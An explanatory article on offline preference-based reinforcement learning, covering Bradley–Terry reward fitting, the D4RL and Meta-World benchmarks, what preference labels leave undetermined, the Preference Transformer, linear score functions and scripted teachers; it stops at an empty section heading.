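# Offline preference-based reinforcement learning with Bradley–Terry rewards

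## Learning a policy from recorded behaviour and comparisons

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains a controller, such as the software that moves a robot's joints, from a fixed archive of recorded behaviour and a small number of judgements about which of two short stretches of that behaviour is better. The controller does not act while it learns, and nobody has to write a numerical score for the task. The usual method fits a scoring function to the judgements, uses it to score the whole archive, and runs a learning algorithm on the scored data. Most of the research uses simulated robots, because a simulator makes it easy to test how well the finished controller performs.

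### States, actions, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts step by step in an environment. A standard example is the hopper, a simulated one-legged figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot that must hop forward without falling. In the version documented on the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, the *state* is a list of 11 numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. The *action* is three torques, one for each hinge, each between −1 and 1. An action lasts 0.008 seconds of simulated time, after which the simulator returns the next state. A *transition* is a record of one state, the action and the next state, and a *trajectory* is a sequence of transitions. A *policy*, written π(a|s), is the rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random.

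The *reward* is a number assigned to each step. The hopper receives 1 for each step it is upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode ends if the torso drops to a height of 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians, and otherwise after 1,000 steps (eight simulated seconds).

A good policy collects a lot of reward over time. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard objective, the expected *discounted return*:

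$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. A hopper that receives a reward of 3 per step would have a discounted return of 300 if it could hop forever, but only about 55 if it falls after 20 steps. The reward formula contains no penalty for falling, so a fall lowers the return only by ending the rewards the hopper would have received afterwards.

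The *value function* V^π(s) is the expected discounted return from state s onward under policy π. The *Q-function* Q^π(s,a) is the same quantity when the first action is a and the policy takes over from the next step:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

Anyone who knew Q accurately could improve a policy by taking the action with the highest Q in each state. In practice, a neural network estimates Q. Training moves each estimate towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, so each estimate depends on other estimates.

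### Why recorded data makes learning harder

If the network overrates a violent twist of the foot in mid-stride, an agent that learns online, by acting, will try the twist, fall, collect little reward and lower its estimate. An agent that learns offline has only the recordings, and if they never show that twist in that state, nothing in the data corrects the mistake. Because learning favours actions with high Q, it tends to select the ones that the network overrates, and their inflated values then raise the estimates for earlier states.

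*Distributional shift* is the mismatch between the recorded actions and those of the new policy. According to *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), training updates the value estimates only at actions in the dataset but doesn't restrict the policy to those actions, so the mismatch can grow without limit. Narrow data makes the mismatch worse. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021), which studies agents that resume acting after offline training, notes that an agent easily strays from data generated by a single policy.

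An online algorithm trained on recorded data without any safeguard can fail almost completely. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) trained soft actor-critic, a strong online algorithm, this way on recorded hopper data, half of which came from an expert. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100, the resulting policy scored 1.6, while copying the recorded actions scored 111.9.

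The common remedy is *pessimism*: the algorithm gives a low value to actions that the data do not support, such as the untested twist of the foot, so that the policy avoids them. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) describes the shared idea as optimising a lower bound on performance, with a penalty for actions that lead outside the data. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) names two common ways to do this. An algorithm can keep the new policy close to the one that made the recordings, or it can learn a value function that lies below the true one.

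Pessimism confines the policy to what the recordings contain, so their *coverage* matters, meaning how well they represent the states and actions that a given policy would visit. The usual theoretical condition, which Li and colleagues adopt, requires the data to cover only the best policy, not everything the hopper could do. The ratio d*(s,a)/μ(s,a) must stay bounded over all state-action pairs, where d*(s,a) is how often the best policy visits a pair and μ(s,a) is how often that pair occurs in the data. Recordings of only excellent hopping meet this condition even though they contain no information about falling, but recordings of only stumbles fail it.

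*Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to train a network to predict the recorded action from the recorded state, without estimating values or using rewards. This makes it the natural baseline for any method that claims to benefit from rewards. On hopper data from a half-trained policy, Fu and colleagues found that the best pessimistic method, which does use rewards, outscored cloning by 58.0 to 29.0.

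The margin is not always so wide. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) compared cloning with five other methods, all of which had access to the true reward. Averaged over three new hopper datasets of different skill levels, cloning scored 95.4 and the best method 96.1, so even the true reward added less than one point. On mazes that a four-legged robot must cross, the averages were 47.0 and 72.8. These figures come from the best point in each training run, which inflates every method's score, but the gap is still much larger on the mazes.

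### D4RL and Meta-World

D4RL is a public collection of offline datasets, each paired with a simulator for scoring. Its locomotion datasets cover three simulated walkers, the hopper, half-cheetah and walker2d, at several levels of skill. "Random" data comes from an untrained network. For "medium", Fu and colleagues trained a policy online, stopped early and recorded a million transitions. "Medium-replay" contains all the learner's experience up to that level, about 200,000 transitions for the hopper. "Medium-expert" mixes expert and weaker behaviour in equal parts, and "expert" contains only expert behaviour. In the maze datasets, a ball or a four-legged robot mostly travels between goals other than the one used for testing, so a learner has to combine parts of different recordings, such as a path from A to B and another from B to C, to find a route from A to C. The kitchen datasets record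 human demonstrations with a robot arm. The demonstrations in the "complete" set carry out all the required subtasks in order, while none in the "mixed" set does.

To put tasks on one scale, D4RL converts a policy's undiscounted return into a normalised score:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}}$$

The cloned hopper policy with a score of 29.0 had a return of 923.5, against 3,234.3 for the expert. Scores can exceed 100 because the expert is only a reference point. Younis and colleagues, who still call D4RL the default offline benchmark, have regenerated its tasks because the original software is no longer maintained. The new data is not identical to the old. Their separate locomotion datasets use stronger experts as the reference, so a score of 100 on their walker2d represents 1.49 times the return it does in D4RL.

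The manipulation tasks come from *Meta-World*, in which Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) built 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, including opening a drawer and pushing an object to a goal. The state is always 39 numbers, and the action moves the gripper and sets the force of its fingers. The reward runs from 0 to 10, where 10 means the task is solved, but papers usually report the *success rate*, the share of attempts that solve the task. An older reward function reached about 1,200 on the pick-and-place task. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that its replacement was undocumented and that published results across the two versions are not comparable. The same problem affects preference research when a program computes the judgements from the benchmark's reward, because two reward functions can rank the same pair of segments differently.

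Meta-World is also a set of simulators, not recordings, so research groups have to make or borrow their data. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), for instance, ran the scripted expert controllers that come with the benchmark, sampled 4,000 segments of 32 steps for each task and paired them into 2,000 comparisons. Two papers can therefore report results on the same Meta-World task even though their policies were trained on quite different behaviour.

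### The problem and the four steps

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, state the problem exactly. The learner receives trajectories without rewards. They may come from one policy or many, from random actions, or from demonstrations of other tasks. It also has access to a judge who can compare a small number of segments from those trajectories. Writing σ for a segment and y for the judge's label, the inputs are

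$$\mathcal{D}=\{(s,a,s')\},\qquad \mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}=\{(\sigma^{0},\sigma^{1},y)\},\quad y\in\{0,\,0.5,\,1\}$$

where 0.5 marks a tie. The goal is a policy with the highest possible J(π) under the *true reward*, which the learner never sees. On a benchmark the true reward exists, and researchers strip it from the data and keep it for scoring.

For the hopper, the usual pipeline goes like this:

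1. Choose pairs. A program cuts segments out of the recorded trajectories, for example 25 consecutive steps (0.2 simulated seconds), and draws two at a time, either at random or by some estimate of which comparison would be most informative.
2. Collect labels. A person watches the two clips and picks the better one, or a program adds up the true reward in each and picks the larger sum.
3. Fit a reward. A small neural network reads one state and action and outputs a number. Training adjusts the network until the preferred segment tends to have the higher total, using the Bradley–Terry model to turn a difference in totals into a probability of preference.
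4. Relabel and train. The network writes its number onto every transition in the dataset, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on those numbers as though they were the true reward.

The fourth step depends heavily on the third. Five hundred pairs of 25-step segments cover at most 25,000 transitions, or 2.5% of a million. The learned reward has to extrapolate to the rest, and the policy will optimise it where it is wrong as readily as where it is right. The benchmark score is measured only after the fourth step, so it reflects the quality of the recordings and the pessimism of the algorithm as well as the quality of the learned reward.

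Researchers still use this procedure. *PrefMoE* (2026) reports that the most common kind of reward model in the field is a network that scores each state-action pair separately, and uses this model as a baseline called MR (Markovian reward). *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds machine-generated preference labels for extra pairs but otherwise follows the same steps.

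### From live behaviour to recordings

Modern learning from comparisons began with agents that could act in their environment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. The policy acted and trained on the current learned reward, people compared new one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and the reward network was refitted to all the comparisons so far. With 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, a simulated hopper robot learned to do repeated backflips without a hand-written reward.

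Christiano and colleagues found that ending an episode when the robot falls reveals information about the task even when the reward is hidden, so they removed these endings and used a penalty instead. This matters for the offline version because the standard hopper environment by default ends an episode when the robot falls.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports an experiment in which all the comparisons were gathered at the start of training, and this worked badly. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies. The policy had moved on to behaviour that the early comparisons did not cover. The paper concludes that human feedback generally has to continue throughout training. The offline setting rules this out by design, but a pessimistic policy is partly protected because it stays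 close to the recordings from which the compared segments were taken. It therefore has less room to drift away from the kind of behaviour the judge saw. How much this helps depends on coverage and on which segments the judge compared.

In the workshop paper *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) proposed the fully offline version, which the 2023 paper revised and renamed OPRL. They wanted to improve safety and reduce cost. Showing a person a new clip means running the behaviour on a physical machine, which may be dangerous, or in a simulator good enough to stand in for one. A recorded clip only needs replaying, and the policy is then trained without new trials. On a small D4RL maze, a policy trained with 15 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained with the true reward on a million transitions. In an open maze, the method trained a policy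 to circle anticlockwise from recordings that contained no complete circle. *OPRIDE* (2026) still uses OPRL as a baseline on Meta-World.

In both versions of the paper, Shin and his co-authors also ran a simpler check. They replaced every reward in the D4RL datasets with zero or a constant, and on many of the datasets the policies did about as well as with the original rewards.

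## The Bradley–Terry reward model and what comparisons can determine

The third step of the pipeline fits a reward to the labels using a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. The model makes reward learning a classification problem, in which the network is trained to output rewards that predict the judge's choices. But many different reward functions predict the same labels equally well, and for a hopper some of them make falling over the best policy.

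### The preference probability and the loss

Let r̂(s,a) be the learned reward and R̂(σ) its sum over the steps of a segment σ. The probability that the judge prefers σ¹ to σ⁰ is

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^0)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^0))}}$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the preference probability depends only on the difference between the two total rewards. Equal totals give each option a probability of 0.5. The option with the higher total is preferred with probability 0.731 when the difference is 1 and 0.953 when it is 3.

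The network learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all labelled pairs. In the notation of Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, where y = 1 means that the judge prefers σ¹ and y = 0 that the judge prefers σ⁰, the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\big[\,y\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0)+(1-y)\log P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)\,\big]$$

Suppose the network gives σ¹ a total of 3 and σ⁰ a total of 2. It then predicts that the judge will pick σ¹ with probability 0.731. If the judge picked σ¹, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the judge picked σ⁰, the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313. A tie, with y = 0.5, gives the average, 0.813. The loss on a tie is lowest (0.693) when the totals are equal. The model has no separate probability for ties, so a tie counts as half a vote for each segment.

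A decisive label always pushes the preferred total higher relative to the other. When the network agrees with the judge, the loss falls from 0.313 at a difference of 1 to 0.127 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, and it approaches zero only as the difference goes to infinity. The strength of the push is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the difference, which is P − y. In the example, the derivative is −0.269 if the label agrees with the network and 0.731 if it doesn't, so surprising labels change the network most.

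Because R̂ is an unweighted sum, the training signal is the same for every step in a segment. If the robot stumbles in one step of a preferred 25-step segment, the update raises the predicted reward for the stumble along with the other 24 steps. Only other pairs, in which a stumble appears in the rejected segment, can correct this.

### What the labels leave open

When two segments each have 25 steps, adding a constant c to the learned reward at every step raises both totals by 25c. The difference between the totals stays the same, and so does every predicted probability. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore cannot determine c, no matter how many there are.

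This matters when episodes can differ in length. Suppose one policy earns 1 per step by lunging forward and falls after 10 steps, while another earns 0.5 per step and stays up for 100. Their totals are 10 and 50, so staying up is better. If we subtract 1 from every step's reward, the totals become 0 and −50, and falling is better. Yet comparisons of equal-length segments don't change. For example, 25 steps at 0.5 still total 12.5 less than 25 steps at 1. The ranking also reverses with discounting. With γ = 0.99, the totals are about 9.6 and 31.7 before the subtraction and 0 and −31.7 after it.

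Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove the general version in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their example, an agent on a grid receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is +1 per step instead, the best policy avoids the goal forever. In their experiments on grids where episodes can end early, policies trained this way performed catastrophically with both human and computed labels unless the researchers added a correction.

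If every episode has the same length, or none ever ends, adding a constant to every reward changes all policies' returns equally and leaves their ranking the same. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is partly why researchers so often give tasks a fixed length, as Christiano and colleagues did when they removed the endings that followed a fall. In offline learning, the recordings often already contain such endings. The algorithm counts everything after a recorded fall as worth zero, so the constant determines whether ending the episode looks better or worse than continuing.

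The labels also don't determine how reward is spread within a segment. Suppose the hopper's stride lasts exactly 25 steps, the same as a segment. Every segment of steady hopping then contains one full stride, wherever it starts. A learned reward that puts the whole stride's reward on the push-off gives the same totals as one that spreads it evenly, so labels on steady hopping can't distinguish them. The difference matters if a policy finds a way to hold the push-off posture, because the first function rewards that posture far more than the second does.

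Some of this freedom is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out what unlimited comparisons would determine about the reward. If the judge compares only complete trajectories, the comparisons cannot detect an added reward term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state that is zero where an episode ends and has the same value at all starting states. The intermediate terms cancel along a trajectory, so this *potential shaping* moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing which policies are best.

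Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition if the judge instead compares fragments of every length and errs exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. This would determine the constant too, but it depends on comparisons that nobody collects, such as one transition against an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero by definition. They leave open the case where fragments have a minimum or maximum length, so the theorem doesn't cover a dataset made only of 25-step pairs.

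A third ambiguity concerns scale. Judges differ in how consistent they are, which one can write as a factor β in front of the difference:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(R(\sigma^1)-R(\sigma^0))}}$$

The labels determine only the product of β and R. Suppose the true totals of two segments differ by 1. The fitted totals will differ by 1 if the judge picks the better segment 73% of the time, and by 2.94 if a more careful judge picks it 95% of the time. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the best policy, so a uniformly careful or careless judge does little harm, except to algorithm settings tuned for a particular reward range.

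Uneven care is worse because it distorts the relative weights in the learned reward. Suppose a judge spots falls 95% of the time but picks the faster of two upright hoppers only 60% of the time, even though both differences are worth 1 in true reward. The fitted differences are 2.94 for falls and 0.41 for speed. Falls then get about seven times too much weight relative to speed, and a policy trained on this reward may be too cautious.

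A judge who never errs provides less information than one whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. Knox and colleagues give an example with a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that yields either a win or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is better on average if the win is worth 11, but worse if it is worth 9. An unerring judge shown the outcomes ranks them win, safe, loss in both cases, so the labels don't determine which action is best. Bradley–Terry errors would reveal the answer, because the judge would prefer the safe outcome to the win slightly more often when the win is worth 9. But the judge would make this error only about once in 8,100 comparisons for a win of 9 and once in 60,000 for a win of 11, so the two cases look the same with 500 labels. This matters for benchmark research, where a scripted teacher usually picks the option with the larger total reward.

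### How common settings fix the zero point

An implementation has to output definite numbers, so something settles the constant. Papers seldom discuss the choice.

In the simplest case, the average level of the learned reward depends on how the network was initialised. The MR network that Kim and colleagues use as a baseline has two layers of 256 units and no activation function on its output. Its output bias adds the same learned constant to every step's reward. When the two segments are the same length, their contributions to the bias's gradient cancel, so the preference loss leaves the bias at its starting value. Changes elsewhere in the network can still shift the average reward, but the loss doesn't favour one average over another.

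Many implementations pass the output through the function tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a common way to put several reward networks on one scale before averaging them. Tanh limits how far the zero point can drift but doesn't hold it in one place. For example, the pairs (0.9, 0.4), (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.4, −0.9) all fit within the range and differ only by a constant.

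Regularisation does determine the constant. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) adds a penalty on the squared reward. The labels don't depend on the constant, so the penalty alone sets it, and the average squared reward is smallest when the constant makes the average reward zero. Removing the penalty cut the method's score on the hopper's medium-replay data from 73.6 to 10.4, and on walker2d from 59.9 to 4.9. The method fits a Q-function directly to the labels, and Hejna and Sadigh think that its values grew without limit when the penalty was removed. The drop is therefore partly specific to that method, and it doesn't show that zero is the right average.

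Another common step comes after the reward network has finished training. Choi and colleagues rescale the rewards so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest 1. This *min-max rescaling* means that no step ever has a negative reward, so carrying on never costs anything, which generally favours long episodes. But it doesn't always protect the upright hopper. Applied to the two trajectories above, these choices give:

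| Version of the reward | Per step, lunging | Per step, staying up | Total, falling after 10 steps | Total, 100 steps upright |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 50 |
| Subtract 1 from every step | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −50 |
| Average recorded step set to 0 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| Min-max, if the worst recorded step is 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Min-max, if the worst recorded step is 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 50 |

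All five versions rank every pair of equal-length segments in the same order. Under min-max rescaling, staying up is the better policy only if the lowest original reward of any step in the dataset is below about 0.44, so a few recorded steps of a robot lying on the ground could determine which policy is better.

The formula in the appendix of "Preference Transformer" also shifts the zero point of the reward. It subtracts the return of the best recorded trajectory from each step's reward, divides by the gap between the best and worst returns, and multiplies by the maximum episode length. Applied as written, the formula makes every step's reward negative whenever the best return exceeds the largest single-step reward, so a hopper would get a higher return by falling early.

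Two papers can thus use the same labels and network and still give their offline algorithms different tasks. This difference may not show in the final score. If most of the recordings contain long stretches of upright hopping, a pessimistic algorithm may keep the hopper upright even when the learned reward is higher for falling.

### Whether judges add up rewards

We have so far assumed that a judge sums the reward over each clip, with some error, but people may not judge clips this way. In the grid task of Knox and colleagues, one clip shows two steps along the shortest path to the goal and another shows two wasted steps. Both total −2, so a judge who sums rewards is indifferent, but most people would presumably pick the first. In another of their examples, one car speeds towards a wall and the clip ends before it crashes, while a second car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip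 has the higher total because it doesn't include the penalty for the crash. Knox and colleagues found that people's choices were predicted better by a model based on regret, meaning how far a clip's decisions fall short of the best ones, than by summed reward.

When people judge behavior by where it seems likely to lead, the fitted Bradley–Terry reward reflects those expectations. Kim and colleagues plotted a learned reward for a four-legged robot in a large D4RL maze and found that it rose as the robot neared the goal, although the true reward is zero until the robot arrives. Such a reward can make learning easier by providing guidance along the way. It can also mislead, because the offline algorithm adds up the learned rewards over time, so a policy may gain by lingering near the goal.

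One response is to get people to judge the way the preference model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of getting people to follow a chosen model, including the summed-reward one. Showing people the computed totals worked, but it requires the reward function that the labels are supposed to reveal. Training people in the model beforehand also produced close agreement. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant for some models in some settings. The training didn't carry over well to a new task, where people failed to follow one of the models at all, possibly from fatigue. Projects that rely on trained judges may therefore have to retrain them for each task.

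### The Preference Transformer

The other response is to change the model. The usual reward network assumes that the reward at a step depends only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally towards the judgement. Kim and colleagues dropped both assumptions. A person watching a video remembers what came before, and may judge the whole video by one dramatic moment.

Their *Preference Transformer* replaces the plain sum with a weighted one:

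$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_t w_t^1\,\hat r_t^1\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_t w_t^0\,\hat r_t^0\big)+\exp\big(\sum_t w_t^1\,\hat r_t^1\big)}$$

Here r̂ₜ depends on all states and actions up to step t, and the weight wₜ depends on the whole segment, including steps after t.

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence and learns how much each position should draw on the others, a mechanism called attention. The first part of the model is a transformer that summarizes the segment at each step, using only that step and earlier ones. A second layer turns each summary into a reward r̂ₜ and two vectors, a query and a key. For each step i, the layer multiplies step i's query by the keys of all steps t and converts the products into positive weights that sum to 1. The importance weight wₜ is the average of the weights that step t receives from all steps i.

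The weights therefore sum to 1 over a segment, and the model compares weighted averages. Suppose a four-step segment has rewards 1, 1, 1 and −3, where the last step is a fall, and the judge compares it with a segment whose rewards are all 0. With equal weights, its average is 0 and the model gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred. If the fall has weight 0.7 and the other steps 0.1 each, the average is −1.8, and the chance that the judge prefers the segment with the fall drops to 14%. A constant added to every r̂ₜ still cancels, so the zero point is still undetermined.

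The importance weights help the model fit the labels but aren't used to train the policy, because Kim and colleagues relabel the data with r̂ₜ alone. In the example, the offline algorithm would receive rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −3, which total 0, even though the model predicts that the judge strongly dislikes the segment. The rewards also depend on history, while the offline algorithm assumes they depend only on the current state and action, which Hejna and Sadigh call theoretically inconsistent. Giving the policy and value networks some history too, by adding the previous predicted reward as an input, lowered the average from 49.4 to 37.8 on the mazes and from 83.7 to 76.9 on locomotion.

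For their main test, Kim and colleagues themselves labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of 100-step segments per dataset. They then trained policies with implicit Q-learning, a standard pessimistic algorithm, and averaged the results over 8 runs. AntMaze is the group of D4RL datasets in which the four-legged robot crosses a maze, and the locomotion average covers two hopper and two walker2d datasets. The last row of the table comes from a rerun by Hejna and Sadigh.

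| Reward used for training | AntMaze average | Locomotion average |
|---|---:|---:|
| True reward | 58.8 | 84.4 |
| Human labels, MR | 20.2 | 62.4 |
| Human labels, recurrent network with equal weights | 24.3 | 71.0 |
| Human labels, Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 |
| Scripted labels, MR | 26.3 | 79.6 |
| Scripted labels, Preference Transformer | 50.0 | 80.1 |
| Human labels, MR retuned by Hejna and Sadigh | not run | 87.8 |

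With human labels, the Preference Transformer scores nearly as well on locomotion as training with the true reward, and it beats MR by an average of 21 points. About 86% of that lead comes from one dataset, hopper medium-replay, where the Preference Transformer scored 84.5 and MR scored 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30. On the two walker2d datasets, the methods score within two points of each other.

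The Preference Transformer's average lead on locomotion disappeared when Hejna and Sadigh retrained MR on the same human labels, with careful tuning and random 64-step portions of the 100-step segments. MR averaged 87.8 over five runs, above the figures that Kim and colleagues reported for both the Preference Transformer and the true reward. On the hopper's medium-replay data, MR reached 70.2, far above its original 11.6 but still below the Preference Transformer. On four robot-arm datasets it averaged 79.7, against 74.7 for the Preference Transformer. Hejna and Sadigh took the Preference Transformer's scores from the original paper and didn't retune it, so their rerun doesn't show that MR is the better model, only that a weak baseline can account for the original gap. They also found that MR performs worse if its reward network trains for too few or too many steps, and that the right number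 is hard to find without using extra labels for validation.

Hejna and Sadigh didn't rerun the mazes, so tuning hasn't been shown to explain the larger gap there, 49.4 against 20.2. That gap also isn't good evidence about how people judge, because it is almost as wide with scripted labels, which a program produces by adding up the true reward with equal weights, exactly as the MR model assumes. If the advantage came from modelling human attention to dramatic moments, it should shrink when no human is involved. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to history gives the learned reward a more helpful shape, which could be true for either kind of label.

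The advantage doesn't extend to every task. Choi and colleagues compared the two models on eight Meta-World tasks with 500 scripted labels, and the average success rates were almost equal, at 40.9% for the Preference Transformer and 40.4% for MR. The clearest case for history-dependent rewards is a behaviour that can't be recognised from one moment. In an online experiment with 300 human labels, Kim and colleagues trained a hopper to do a double backflip. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't reflect how many rotations the hopper has completed, and the agent trained with such a reward failed.

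### The linear score function

Choi and colleagues changed a different part of the formula. They write the preference probability with a general *score function* φ:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0)=\frac{\phi(\hat R(\sigma^1))}{\phi(\hat R(\sigma^0))+\phi(\hat R(\sigma^1))}$$

The usual model uses φ(x) = exp(x). Their model uses φ(x) = x and sets each step's reward to 1 + tanh(f), where f is the network's raw output, so that totals are always positive. Totals of 3 and 2 then give a probability of 3/5, or 0.6, instead of the usual model's 0.731.

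A given preference probability corresponds to a fixed difference between totals in the exponential model and to a fixed ratio in the linear model. Suppose the judge prefers segment B to A 73.1% of the time, and C to B equally often. The exponential model can give A, B and C totals of 1, 2 and 3. The linear model needs each total to be 2.72 times the last, for example 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. These totals put B and C 12.7 apart but A and B only 4.7 apart, so the linear model stretches the differences among good segments.

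Choi and colleagues describe this as equivalent to taking the exponential of the ordinary learned reward. The equivalence is exact for segment totals but not for single steps, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and a network that adds up step rewards can only approximate that product.

With the linear function, the labels bear on the reward's zero point but no longer on its scale, because adding a constant to every step changes the ratios and multiplying every reward by a constant does not. In principle this would help with the falling hopper, but Choi and colleagues apply min-max rescaling afterwards, which moves the zero point again.

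Stretching the reward is a problem if the aim is to recover the true reward. If the judge follows the ordinary model, a sure total of 2 and an even chance of 1 or 3 are equally good. Their expected values after taking exponentials are 7.4 and 11.4, so a policy trained on the stretched reward would prefer the gamble.

The linear model probably helps during training. In the exponential model with tanh outputs, a 25-step total can range from −25 to 25, but a difference of only 5 brings the loss down to 0.007. Once the network has separated bad segments from good ones by that much, the labels comparing them hardly affect it any more. In the linear model, totals of 30 and 25 still leave a loss of 0.61, so training keeps pushing the segments' totals apart, including those of good and very good segments.

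Choi and colleagues ran an ablation with scripted labels on 500 pairs per task and averaged the results over six runs. For MR, replacing the exponential function with the linear one raised the success rate at pressing a button from above from 9.6% to 36.9%. A policy trained with zero reward scored 12.1% on the same data, so the exponential version had learned nothing useful on this task. Training with the true reward gave 88.3%. The linear function also brought large gains in turning a dial (50.2% to 77.3%), sweeping an object into a hole (24.8% to 49.7%) and pulling a lever (50.5% to 70.2%). Three of the eight tasks changed by less than two points. The average across all eight rose from 40.4% to 53.7%.

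With 200 labels from one of the paper's authors on a new button-pressing dataset, the linear function raised MR from 38.0% to 43.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The linear function didn't help the Preference Transformer, whose score fell on three of the four tasks tested.

Much of MR's gain from the linear score function may come from faster training. In the main experiments, the reward networks made 300 passes over the labels. When Choi and colleagues increased this to 5,000, MR with the ordinary exponential averaged 56.7%, slightly above the linear version's 53.7% after 300. They ran both score functions at both lengths only for their full method, which trains on ranked lists of segments. With that method, the linear function led by 29 points after 300 passes (74.8% against 45.9%) and by 6.5 after 5,000 (81.0% against 74.6%). Most of the remaining lead comes from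 one task, pressing a button behind a wall. The linear result printed for that task may be a copying error, because it matches the one for the other button task to the second decimal place, including the standard deviation.

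## Where the preference labels come from and which segments are compared

Preference labels for offline datasets come from programs that read the benchmark's true reward, from the researchers themselves, or from paid workers with no background in robotics. Programs are the cheapest source, but their labels often differ from people's. Whatever the source, most experiments use only a few hundred comparisons drawn from up to a million recorded steps, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each comparison.

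### Scripted teachers

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, uses scripted teachers that pick the segment with the larger total true reward. It uses them because collecting new human labels for every algorithm tested would take too long. A program can label thousands of pairs quickly, and other groups can reproduce its labels exactly.

An exact program also separates segments whose totals differ by amounts too small for a person to see, so researchers often set a threshold below which two segments count as tied. On Meta-World, where a 25-step segment can total up to 250, Choi and colleagues treat two segments as equally good if their totals differ by less than 12.5, or half a point per step on average. They took this value from B-Pref's rule for a policy of medium skill. A smaller threshold improved the results of their own method, which ranks segments, but it requires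 a judge who can see smaller differences. A threshold of 25 removed most of the method's advantage on a button-pressing task.

B-Pref includes several imperfect teachers as well. Two of the imperfections fit into the Bradley–Terry formula, with the true reward r in place of the learned one:

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big)}{\sum_{i\in\{0,1\}}\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\big)}$$

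H is the number of steps in a segment. A *stochastic* teacher has a finite β, so it sometimes picks the worse segment. A *myopic* teacher has γ below 1, which gives more weight to the end of the segment, just as a person might remember the last moments best. (This γ is separate from the discount factor used to train the policy.) With γ = 0.9 and 25 steps, the last six steps carry about half of the total weight.

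The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. If two Meta-World segments differ by 12.5 in reward, a teacher with β = 1 picks the worse one about four times in a million, so it is almost deterministic. With β = 0.1, it picks the worse one 22% of the time.

*RIME* (2024), which studies learning from noisy preferences, describes two more of B-Pref's teachers. A *skipping* teacher gives no label when both segments' total rewards fall below a threshold, like a person who sees nothing worth choosing in either clip. A *mistaken* teacher flips the correct label with a fixed probability ε. Stochastic teachers err mostly on close pairs, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, but random flips are just as common on obvious pairs, such as steady hopping against a fall. Errors on obvious pairs are more damaging because surprising labels change the network most.

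According to the review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the two algorithms in B-Pref's experiments, both of which learned online, performed well only when the teacher made no errors. In the offline setting, Shin and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Choi and colleagues all use errorless teachers for their main scripted experiments, so their scores are closer to a best case.

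### Labels from the researchers themselves

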